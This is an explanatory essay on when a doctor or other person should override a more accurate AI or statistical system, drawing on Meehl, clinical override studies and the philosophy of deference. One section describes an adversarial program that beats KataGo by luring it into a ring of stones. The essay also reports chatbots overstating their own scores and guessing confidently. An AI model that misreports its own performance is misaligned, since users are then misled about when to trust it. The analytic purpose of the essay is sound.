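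Some psychologists have denied that any group's figure can apply to an individual. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells a dispute that Paul Meehl took up in his 1954 book. The personality psychologist Gordon Allport held that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial". He wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, that delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, and someone who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which.

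A doctor could likewise say that the system is either right or wrong about this patient, and that the other 999 have nothing to do with it. That may be true, but it doesn't help her choose, because she doesn't know all the causes and has to act on what she does know. Her own experience is also a set of past cases, often a small one that nobody has counted. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1952 that if every patient were unique in the sense that matters, doctors could not learn from their earlier patients either.

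Meehl took a position between the two but closer to Hill's. He agreed that a clinician may notice something about an individual that no table includes. But once the clinician uses it to make a definite prediction, someone can record whether that prediction comes true, and do the same for all the clinician's other predictions. If the clinician can see what is special about individuals, those predictions should be more accurate over many cases.

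Recht thinks that scoring by average accuracy almost guarantees that a good formula will do better than a person. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them have a clot. A rule that predicts "clot" for all of them is right 70 times. A doctor who sees only those records will do worse on average if she predicts "no clot" for some patients, because she can't tell which ones don't have a clot. The best rule is to predict the most common outcome for each group of identical records, and a good formula comes close to doing that. To beat it reliably, a person needs information that isn't in the record. The argument holds only if there are few possible outcomes, the future resembles the past and the average is what matters.

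Before anyone knows which patients the system will get wrong, each patient has the best chance of a correct diagnosis under the policy that is right most often for people with the same known features. This is true even though patients care about their own outcome rather than an average. A doctor who rejects that policy because her patient is an individual would give that patient worse odds.

Ideally, then, she would use the group of earlier patients who match this one in every relevant way she knows about. But narrow groups contain few patients. In the second hospital, the system was right on 26 of the 50 unusual patients, so its true accuracy on patients like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 66%. If only eight earlier patients were young and pregnant and had moved during the scan, and the system was right on four of them, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 16% to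 84%. From that range, she can't tell whether she should always follow the system on these patients or never follow it.

Statisticians usually combine the narrow group's figure with that of a broader one, giving the narrow figure more weight as the narrow group gets larger. One simple method adds imaginary patients for whom the system is right at the broader group's rate. With 20 of them at the overall rate of 90%, the system's estimated accuracy for the group of eight becomes (4 + 18) ÷ 28, or about 79%. The number 20 is a judgment about how much such groups tend to differ, and it should be smaller if they differ a lot. On these figures, the doctor should trust the system less than usual with this patient, but much more than if it were right only half the time.

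A doctor should also decide which of a patient's features matter before she sees whether the system agrees with her. Nearly every patient belongs to some small group in which the system has done badly, so if she looks for such a group only after a disagreement, she will usually find one.

### Weak spots in very strong systems

The system's 52% on unusual patients is invented, but much stronger systems have had worse weaknesses. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

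In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to escape. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

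Attempts to repair the weakness had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had trained it on positions from the attack. The researchers trained another version against a series of new attackers, and built a Go program with a different type of neural network. All three defences stopped some known attacks, but fresh attackers trained against each one won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively, mostly with variations on the same ring.

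Such rings almost never arise in normal games, so they barely affect KataGo's average. But an opponent who can choose the positions can create one in every game. An average from ordinary use is therefore a poor guide wherever someone gains from making the system fail, as a fraudster does with a bank's fraud detector. Patients with chest pain rarely try to fool anyone, so the doctor can trust the hospital's record more.

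Pelrine's wins are also a rare case of a weaker player being right to disagree with a much stronger one. He knew of one specific failure in KataGo, how to recognise it and that it happened reliably, though his general judgment about Go was no better than the program's. It took another, specially trained program to find that failure, and players who only suspected that KataGo had a flaw somewhere would have kept losing.

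Some weaknesses involve tasks that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 such questions, which they developed from ones that some model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. But they averaged 86% when they got credit only for questions they answered correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions.

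Such a gap could arise in two ways. A model might have a small chance of error on every question. If it is right 97% of the time on each try and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row on about 86% of questions. Or it might be completely reliable on most questions and erratic on a few. A person deciding when to override the model needs to know which is the case. They can't predict random errors, but they can expose many of them by asking again. If the errors cluster in a few kinds of question, the person can learn to recognise those kinds.

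The exam provides some evidence that errors cluster. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. That share partly reflects the choice of questions, since the researchers started from known failures. Still, users have more reason to check what a model says is in a picture than how it reasons about a written description of it. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do but not how badly it can fail, and someone deciding about a single case needs to know both.

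### Whether a system knows when it is likely to be wrong

If a system's confidence always fell on unusual cases, the doctor would not need to recognise them herself. In the second hospital, the system would report about 92% confidence for ordinary patients and 52% for unusual ones, and she would use her own answer whenever its figure was below her 80%. Even an imperfect signal could help. If the system reported low confidence for 80% of the unusual patients and 5% of the ordinary ones, about 46% of the patients flagged this way would be unusual, well above the break-even share of 30%.

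Confidence figures help a person decide when to override the system only if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones, a property called discrimination. Calibration alone is not enough, because a calibrated system can still report the same 90% for every patient.

Language models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy on difficult questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to state their confidence in each answer to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions. Most models were right less than a tenth of the time but often expressed high confidence, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. The test was harsh because the researchers had kept only questions that earlier models got wrong. Newer models do far better on the exam, so the size of that gap is out of date.

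People and chatbots are both overconfident, but people tend to adjust after a bad performance. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, had people and chatbots estimate their scores before and after several tasks. In one, a version of Google's Gemini correctly identified fewer than one of 20 hand-drawn sketches on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right.

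Part of the cause may be the way developers score their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score at least as well as one that admits doubt. OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on a test of factual questions:

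| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has slightly higher average accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but when it gives an answer, it is right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Someone who has to decide when to rely on a model would be much better off with GPT-5-thinking-mini, because it withholds many of the answers it would have got wrong. The comparison also shows that developers can improve a model's ability to withhold wrong answers without improving its accuracy.

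A system's confident tone is worse evidence that its answer is right than a numerical probability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read a model's explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made readers more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal probabilities, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the internal probabilities contained useful information about uncertainty that the models' usual wording did not convey.

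Doctors often express doubt through a differential diagnosis, a list of the other conditions that could explain the symptoms. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at producing this list. A doctor using such a model should be wary of taking a short list to mean that little else is possible. The 2025 version of MAI-DxO kept a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and committed to a diagnosis once its certainty passed a threshold. To rely on that certainty, a doctor would need to know how often diagnoses at each level of certainty had been right.

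Asking the same question several times gives a second signal, which does not depend on what the system reports about itself. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that even the best models answer roughly one easy question in ten correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Disagreement between attempts is a good reason to look more closely, but agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can misread a scan the same way each time, just as KataGo would have kept misjudging the ring.

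A hospital can check whether its system's reported confidence helps doctors decide when to override it. It can group past cases by confidence level and compare how often the system and the doctors were right in each group. If the doctors were right more often whenever the system reported less than 70% confidence, they have evidence for overriding it in such cases. If they were right less often even at the system's lowest confidence levels, low confidence is a reason to order another test or call a colleague, but not to prefer their own first answer.

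## Testing whether a disagreement is a real exception

The doctor may disagree with the system about a patient even though it has a good record on similar patients and reports high confidence. To override it, she needs a reason that neither the record nor the confidence figure reflects. In his 1954 book, Paul Meehl described the clearest kind of reason, which psychologists call a broken-leg case.

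### The broken leg

Suppose a sociologist has an equation that uses facts such as a professor's age, subject and introversion score to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 90%. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Meehl thought no sensible sociologist would stick with the equation.

Broken legs are missing from the equation because they are rare. If nobody in the sociologist's sample had one, no statistical method could have estimated its effect. People don't need such a sample, because they know from other situations that a broken leg makes it hard to go anywhere. So someone who usually predicts cinema visits much less accurately than the equation can still be right to overrule it when they learn of a broken leg.

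In a 1957 paper, "When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?", Meehl explained why the broken-leg example is convincing. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check. It nearly always keeps people from moving around, whatever their age, job or personality, and nobody needs a disputed theory to predict that. Meehl concluded that people should overrule a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

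Few reasons for overriding a system are that clear. A colleague might expect the professor to stay at home because he has seemed withdrawn lately, but the colleague could be wrong about his mood, and plenty of withdrawn people go to the cinema. The emergency doctor would have a broken-leg case if another hospital phoned to say that it had scanned the patient this morning and found a clot, and the scan was missing from the patient's record. It would not be enough for the patient to look more ill than most.

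Meehl worried that experts would see broken legs where there were none. In their 1989 review for *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote that clinicians who are free to modify a formula's conclusions seem to find too many exceptions, so their mistaken changes outnumber their correct ones. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an experiment that asked people to identify past winners of a baseball award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Participants would have gotten 14 answers right by using this rule for every question, but they averaged fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Their knowledge probably suggested more exceptions.

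### Cues that experts cannot put into words

Meehl's standard, which accepts only facts a person can state and check, may seem too strict. An experienced nurse can sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. If expertise consists partly of responding to cues the expert can't name, the standard will exclude some of it.

An unstated cue can still be tested, because it affects the expert's answers. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) tested five radiologists this way, after they had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. The researchers estimated the probability of each condition from an AI model's output alone, then from the output together with a radiologist's answer. Adding the answer multiplied the probability given to the correct diagnosis by a geometric mean of about 1.5. The radiologists had evidently noticed something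 that the model had missed.

The size of that gain is uncertain because the researchers treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct diagnosis, so a habit shared by all five would count as knowledge. Shah and colleagues also stress that extra knowledge helps only when it is strong enough to change the decision, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

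Older research is less favourable to intuition. Psychologists have split experts' judgments into a part that a simple weighted sum of the evidence can reproduce, a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition, and random noise. Dawes and colleagues report that only the first part was related to the outcome. They also describe a 1972 study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which pathologists rated nine features of each biopsy and then its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a formula combining the nine ratings had a modest one. The pathologists' ratings of individual features therefore contained useful information that was lost in their overall ratings.

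The studies that split judgments this way presented the evidence as a list of coded facts, so they can't show whether experts pick up useful cues from a patient's voice or colour, where an unstated cue seems most likely to help. The doctor therefore shouldn't dismiss a strong hunch, but she can't treat it as a broken leg either. If she notes each hunch when it occurs and later looks up the diagnosis, she can find out how often her hunches are right when the system disagrees. Until she has that record, a hunch is a better reason to order another test than to reject the system's answer.

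### Four questions about a suspected exception

Meehl's argument suggests four questions for someone who wants to override a more accurate system:

1. What do I know that the system does not?
2. Would it change the prediction in most cases where it appears?
3. Is it already reflected in the system's inputs?
4. Would I have cited it if the system had agreed with me?

Many overrides immediately fail the test for a real exception because the person only has a different opinion about the same facts. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which classifies clinicians' reasons for overriding AI recommendations, distinguishes these overrides from those based on extra information. In one example, a patient tells the doctor that they have not been taking their medicine, which the chart does not mention. In another, an experienced physician rejects a recommended drug because of a potassium level that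 the system also had. The physician may be right, but the system's record against people with the same information counts fully against that override.

Extra information often comes from talking to someone. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) gives an example, based on a real case, of a student who told a college adviser that a medical condition made it impossible to walk long distances. The adviser found courses in nearby classrooms, and the student earned high grades. A program that had only the student's academic record could not have taken the condition into account.

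Doctors have beaten formulas in a few medical studies, and Dawes and colleagues point out that the doctors had more information than the formulas. In one study, a critical-care doctor who had examined the patients and taken their histories made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival in intensive care better than such doctors. After each update, users should therefore check what information they have that the system lacks.

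Having extra information isn't enough, however. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl pooled, the experts had information the formula lacked, but they were seldom more accurate. In an early example from 1936, described in a letter to Meehl that Pollock reproduces, three members of the dean's office at Harvard predicted the grades of 100 new students. They used school rank, examination scores, letters of recommendation, activities outside class and a personal statement, while an equation used only the rank and scores. The equation came second among the four predictors, but all four were about equally accurate, so the extra material did little to improve the predictions.

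A fact justifies an override if the person is right in most disagreements where that fact is present. The doctor starts well short of this, because she was right in only 20 of her 100 past disagreements with the system. For any sign she might rely on,

odds that she is right = (20 ÷ 80) × (how often the sign appears when she is right ÷ how often it appears when the system is right)

The sign must therefore be more than four times as common when she is right as when the system is right. Suppose it appeared in 10 of the 20 disagreements where she was right and 8 of the 80 where the system was right. She was right in 10 of those 18 cases, or 56%, so overriding would have produced more correct answers than deferring. If it had appeared in 12 of the 80, she would have been right in only 10 of 22, or 45%, and overriding would have produced two fewer correct answers than deferring. A phone call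 about a clot on another scan would easily meet this standard, but a pale face probably would not.

A fact that is new to the person may not be new to the system. When a doctor notices that a patient's heart is racing, the monitor may already have sent the heart rate to the system. The system can also receive information indirectly. It may have no field for a swollen leg but still have the result of a blood test that is usually abnormal when a clot causes the swelling. A doctor who then treated the swelling as entirely new evidence would count part of it twice.

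The last question guards against reasons people find only because they want a reason to disagree. Suppose the doctor mentions the patient's recent long flight, which can cause clots, only after seeing the system's answer of "no clot". If the system had agreed with her, would she have called the flight decisive? She can find out by writing down her diagnosis and reasons before she looks at the system's answer.

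Dawes ran a version of this check on his colleagues in the psychology department at the University of Oregon. A formula using grades and test scores could have eliminated 55% of the applicants the admissions committee had rejected, without eliminating anyone the committee had accepted. Before adopting the formula, Dawes told the committee it would see only applicants who had passed the formula's cut-off. He then secretly included some who had failed but seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have any chance of admission. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. If Dawes had looked only at the rejected files, he could have found many apparent exceptions, but the same strengths were just as common among applicants who had passed.

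### Information that the AI did not have

Radiologists can often name something they know that an image-reading AI does not, because they see the patient's notes as well as the scan. A shadow on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely cause, and without a cough cancer becomes more likely. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of information is worth.

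In one experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information. The radiologists gave a probability for each condition, and the researchers measured how far it was from the combined judgment of five chest specialists.

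The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict, while seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average. The history therefore contained useful information that the AI lacked. But the radiologists' average error was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 4% improvement is less than 0.01. Part of that improvement may reflect agreement with the specialists rather than accuracy, because the specialists had read the same history. The history did not clearly help more or less when radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, so there is no sign that they used it especially to catch the AI's mistakes.

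The radiologists in the experiment moved towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. In the model that best fitted this behaviour, they gave the AI's evidence too little weight (0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own) and treated it as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist puts the probability at 70% for one patient, and the AI puts it at 40%. If the radiologist treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, it seems to support the diagnosis, because 40% is well above 10%. Giving both opinions full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to about 93%. But the AI assessed the same suspicious shadow and gave a lower probability than the radiologist did, which may be a reason to lower the estimate. The researchers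 estimate that treating the two as independent pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

Agarwal and colleagues cite two follow-ups on who benefits from the AI. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that neither a radiologist's experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who benefited. In 2026, Daniel Martin found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately. The clinical notes may no longer give radiologists an advantage if the AI reads them along with the image, since it then has most of the same information.

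### When overrides beat the system

Some of a person's overrides will be wrong, however carefully they apply the four questions. When a formula predicts that an applicant will succeed at dental school and the admissions committee predicts failure, the committee still has to admit the applicant or turn them away, as Grove and Meehl point out. Whether a person's overrides help overall depends on how these disagreements turn out.

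Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact condition for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a system is more accurate than its user, and whenever the two agree, their answer is the final decision. Then the two together are more accurate than the system alone if and only if the override success rate, the share of the user's overrides that are right, is more than half.

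We can prove this by counting. The person keeps every answer they share with the system, so the final decision differs from the system's only when the person overrides it. A yes-or-no question has one right answer, so in each override exactly one of them is right. As with the hotel reviews, a right override adds one correct answer to the system's total and a wrong one removes one.

The team makes more correct decisions than the system would alone only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. Because the system is more accurate than the person, a team that outperforms the system also outperforms the person.

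Similarly, when the person is more accurate than the system, the team beats the person only if more than half of the person's switches to the system's answer are right. Neither condition involves average accuracy. Campagner and colleagues relate this to a no-free-lunch theorem, under which a rule for combining two opinions generally can't beat both if it uses only their overall accuracy.

Average accuracy still determines how hard the condition is to meet. When the system is more accurate than the person, it is right in more than half of their disagreements, so a person who overrides it at random will be right less than half the time. The emergency doctor would be right in 20% of such overrides. She has to choose her cases well enough to raise that rate above 50%, and the four questions are a way to do so.

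### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their analysis to seven sets of medical decisions. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the answer of a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision.

In one study, radiologists made 1,548 decisions diagnosing knee injuries from MRI scans. They were right 76% of the time on their own, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. They disagreed with it 507 times and overrode it in 440 of those cases. They were right in 202 of the overrides (46%) and wrong in 238, which left them with 36 fewer correct answers than if they had followed the AI. They also changed their minds 12 times after the AI had agreed with them. Eleven of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and one corrected a mistake. In total, they got 46 fewer answers right than the AI, and their final accuracy was 77% compared with its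 80%.

The table adds the other six. Its last column gives the share of all disagreements in which the clinicians' first answer was right. They could expect the same success rate if they chose their overrides at random.

| Task | People alone | System alone | Together | Overrides that were right | People right in all disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 440 (46%) | 44% |
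| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) | 32% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 1,059 (39%) | 32% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 686 (49%) | 43% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 54 (83%) | 52% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 839 (59%) | 55% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,205 (79%) | 58% |

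The team was more accurate than either people or the system alone in only three studies, on spinal fractures, colitis and bowel growths. In all three, people alone were at least as accurate as the system. In every study where the system was more accurate than people, the override success rate was below one half, though in the knee and small-bowel studies the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

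The clinicians had some ability to recognise the system's errors, since they beat random selection in all seven studies. The radiologists reading knee scans barely beat it, at 46% compared with 44%. The ECG readers beat it by more, at 41% compared with 32%, but that baseline was so low that their overrides still did more harm than good.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it. But in the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians overrode the system in 68% to 87% of their disagreements, which doesn't fit that explanation well. A simpler explanation is that the system was right in most of these disagreements, and the clinicians weren't selective enough about when to override it.

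Participants were most selective in the studies of bowel growths and spinal fractures, where they overrode the system in 47% and 56% of disagreements and had by far the highest success rates. But it isn't clear how much of that success came from choosing cases carefully. These were the only two studies with a real AI tool. In the other five, the researchers simulated the AI, and a simulated system's errors may be harder to recognise than a real one's. The spinal study also had only 54 overrides.

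Keeping every verdict that the person and the system share isn't always the best policy, although it simplifies the arithmetic. In the study of bowel growths, clinicians rejected a shared verdict 418 times and were right in 245 of those cases. The general rule is to take every case in which the final decision differs from the system's answer, including those where the person first agreed with the system, and count how often the decision and the answer were each right.

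### Decisions with more than two options

Counting this way also works when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose the emergency doctor has to decide whether the chest pain comes from a clot, a heart attack, pneumonia, a strained muscle or something else. When she and the system disagree, both can be wrong. Overriding the system gains a correct answer if she is right, loses one if the system is right, and leaves the count unchanged if neither is.

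The team is right more often than the system alone if overrides correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a doctor overrides the system 100 times. She is right in 30 cases, the system was right in 25, and neither was right in 45. Only 30% of her overrides are right, but they produce a net gain of five correct answers. A hospital that required more than half of her overrides to be right would wrongly tell her to stop.

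When she and the system disagree on a yes-or-no question, evidence against its answer is equally strong evidence for hers, but when there are several possible diagnoses, that evidence may support a third one instead. Suppose a new fact cuts the chance that the system's diagnosis, pneumonia, is right from 60% to 30%, while her own diagnosis, a clot, has only a 20% chance. She has good reason to doubt the system, but replacing pneumonia with a clot would still make the final diagnosis less likely to be right. She should look for evidence that distinguishes between the remaining possibilities before changing the diagnosis.

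## Choosing between the two judgements or combining them

Suppose the doctor has no decisive fact but thinks a clot is much more likely than the system's estimate of 4%. She could adopt the system's figure, or she could treat it as strong evidence and settle on a probability between the two. Philosophers have debated this choice mostly with human experts in mind, and statisticians have worked out when a compromise will be more accurate than the better judge's own estimate.

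### Replacing one's own reasons

The argument for adopting the figure outright began in legal philosophy. In the 1980s Joseph Raz asked what makes an authority legitimate, using an arbitrator as one example. Two people in a dispute agree to let the arbitrator decide, and the arbitrator weighs the reasons on both sides. If one of them then weighs the decision against his own reasons, he counts those reasons twice and defeats the purpose of arbitration. Raz concluded that a legitimate authority's decision replaces the reasons the authority has already weighed, and he called this replacement pre-emption.

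Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. According to McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, she starts from cases in which you trust someone else's way of reaching beliefs on a subject more than your own. She argues that the authority's belief should then replace your other reasons for and against the claim, rather than be added to them.

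Her main argument concerns track records. Lange (2025) restates it for machines in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, arguing that if a system is reliably more accurate than you, you are most likely to be right if you adopt its verdict, and any compromise between its verdict and yours risks making you less accurate. If the doctor sometimes follows her own impressions instead, she will be wrong in some of the 80 out of 100 disagreements that the system gets right, unless she can tell which cases are exceptions.

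Arnon Keren argues that an expert has usually considered a layperson's reasons already, so a layperson who adds them to the expert's verdict counts them twice. Constantin and Grundmann use a similar idea in *Epistemic Authority* to defend a limited version of pre-emption. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she has reason to think that the authority evaluated her evidence better than she did, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly. Suppose a doctor suspects a clot because of a faint shadow on a scan. If the system has analysed the same scan better than she can and reports no clot, its answer is a reason to think the shadow doesn't mean what she thought it did. This argument applies only to evidence that the system has evaluated.

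### Weighing the verdict with other evidence

Jennifer Lackey objects that people sometimes defer to the wrong authority, and someone who has set aside all their own reasons has no way to notice that an expert is incompetent or corrupt. She thinks people should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions with all the other evidence. If a monitor shows that a patient has no pulse while the patient is chatting to the doctor, the doctor shouldn't set aside what she can see and hear.

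Pre-emption works only if the doctor keeps her own reasons available for checking the system, even when she doesn't use them to reach a diagnosis. A defender of pre-emption can argue that the chatting patient shows the monitor has failed, so it is no longer an authority, but the doctor reaches that conclusion only by using her own evidence about the patient.

Katherine Dormandy's objection applies when the doctor and the system agree. Suppose both conclude that there is a clot, and the doctor later learns that the system had processed another patient's scan. If she had relied on the system alone, she would no longer have a reason to believe there is a clot, but her own reading of the right scan would still give her one. Dormandy also thinks that someone who has looked into a question can often be more confident than the expert's word alone would justify. That seems right if the person has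 found something new, but much less so if, for example, the doctor and the system both relied on the same shadow on the scan.

When a person disagrees with an adviser, Dormandy's advice is close to Zagzebski's. Dormandy holds that the person's opposing reasons lose all their force if the adviser is a true authority, because the authority has presumably taken them into account. They keep some force if the adviser is only moderately better than the person, or if the person has inside information.

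Lange also rejects replacement, and says that an AI's output should contribute to a user's reasons. He would have users defer by default but reconsider when the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or AI gives a different answer, or when the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise users defer, as they would under pre-emption, so the philosophical dispute matters less for overrides than it first seems to. Most of the remaining disagreement concerns information that the system lacks.

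### One extra fact

Suppose the patient mentions that her leg was in a plaster cast last month, which is not in her record. Among patients for whom the system has the same information, a recent cast is six times as common in those with a clot as in those without one. The system's estimate of 4% corresponds to odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying by six gives 6 to 24, or a probability of 20%.

Under strict replacement, the doctor would stay at 4% and ignore a fact that makes a clot five times as likely. Under Constantin and Grundmann's argument, she can use the cast because the system has not evaluated it. Weighing all the evidence also leads to 20%, if she weighs it correctly. But if she forms her own estimate of 60% from the scan, the blood tests and the cast, and then averages it with the system's 4%, she gets 32%. That is too high because she has counted the scan and blood tests a second time,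 through her own less accurate reading of them.

A distinction that the philosopher Ned Hall drew in 2004 explains how to avoid this. A "database expert" deserves deference because they have more information, and an "analyst expert" because they are better at judging what information shows. If a database expert knows everything you know, you should simply adopt their probability. With an analyst, you should adopt the probability they would give if they also had your extra evidence, *E*:

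database expert: your probability of a clot = expert's probability of a clot

analyst expert: your probability of a clot = expert's probability of a clot, given *E*

A diagnostic system may be both, since it has learned from far more patients than any doctor has seen. But it knows less than the doctor about this patient's leg, so she should treat it as an analyst. If it accepts written notes, she can mention the cast and read the new figure. Lange also suggests asking the AI for an updated assessment. If it accepts only scans and test results, she has to adjust the figure from 4% to 20% herself. Either way, she uses what only she knows without going back to her own reading of the scan.

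### The best weight for a numerical estimate

The track-record argument relies on the assumption that any compromise is less accurate than the better judge. This is often false for numerical estimates, because one judge's errors can partly cancel the other's. Suppose the hospital's system and the doctor each predict how many patients will arrive tomorrow. Neither is biased, so their errors average zero over many days. The system's errors have a standard deviation of *s* = 8 patients and the doctor's of *p* = 12. The correlation between their errors is *r* = 0.3, so they tend slightly to be too high or too low on the same days.

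If the doctor's estimate gets weight *w*, then

combined estimate = (1 − *w*) × system's estimate + *w* × doctor's estimate

The average squared error of the combination is

(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*p*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rsp*

The last term is small when the errors are nearly unrelated, which is why combining helps. Plotted against *w*, the expression is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

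*w* = (*s*² − *rsp*) ÷ (*s*² + *p*² − 2*rsp*)

Here *rsp* is 0.3 × 8 × 12 = 28.8, so *w* = (64 − 28.8) ÷ (64 + 144 − 57.6) = 0.23. The doctor's estimate should get about 23% of the weight, even though her typical error is 50% larger than the system's. If the system predicts 140 arrivals and she predicts 160, the best estimate is about 145. The combined estimate has a typical error of about 7.5, compared with 8 for the system alone.

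The best weight depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the doctor | Combined error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31% | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 7.9 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 8.0 |

The weight on the doctor's estimate reaches zero when *r* = *s* ÷ *p*, or 8 ÷ 12. Above that it is negative, so the best estimate lies beyond the system's, on the side away from the doctor's. When the two usually err in the same direction and she errs by more, a system estimate that is lower than hers is probably still too high, and one that is higher than hers is probably still too low. The hospital would need a great deal of data before relying on a negative weight.

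Giving the doctor too much weight does more harm than giving her too little. At a correlation of 0.3, a simple average of the two estimates has an error of 8.1, slightly worse than the system's. Giving her 10% of the weight reduces the error to 7.6, two-thirds of the largest possible reduction, and would still improve on the system alone at any correlation up to about 0.62. A hospital that isn't sure of the correlation should therefore choose a weight below the calculated one.

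To estimate these quantities, the hospital needs past predictions from both the doctor and the system, along with the true numbers. The doctor must record her predictions before seeing the system's, or the two sets will look more alike than they are. If she usually predicts ten patients too many, the hospital should subtract ten from her prediction before combining it with the system's.

### Why shared information matters

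Errors are correlated partly because people and systems use the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models each judge as averaging a set of equally informative clues. The errors of 8 and 12 would fit a system with 45 clues and a doctor with 20. If they share nine clues, the correlation is 9 ÷ √(45 × 20) = 0.3. If the system has all 20 of the doctor's clues, the correlation is 0.67 and the best weight for her judgement is zero.

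In this model, the doctor's estimate should get no weight if the system already has everything she knows. Keren's argument is also most convincing in this case. If the doctor has clues the system lacks, her estimate should get some weight even though the system is more accurate.

The model also shows why sharing reasons is better than averaging conclusions. The doctor and the system have 56 different clues between them. Averaging all 56 directly would give an error of about 7.2, compared with 7.5 for the best combination of their two estimates. Telling the system about the plaster cast has a similar advantage over averaging two probabilities.

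People often overlook the overlap between their own errors and the system's. The radiologists did this when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as separate evidence. If the doctor assumed that her errors and the system's were unrelated, she would give her own estimate 31% of the weight. This mistake hardly matters if the true correlation is 0.3, but at 0.6 it raises the combined error to 8.3, and she would do better to accept the system's estimate unchanged.

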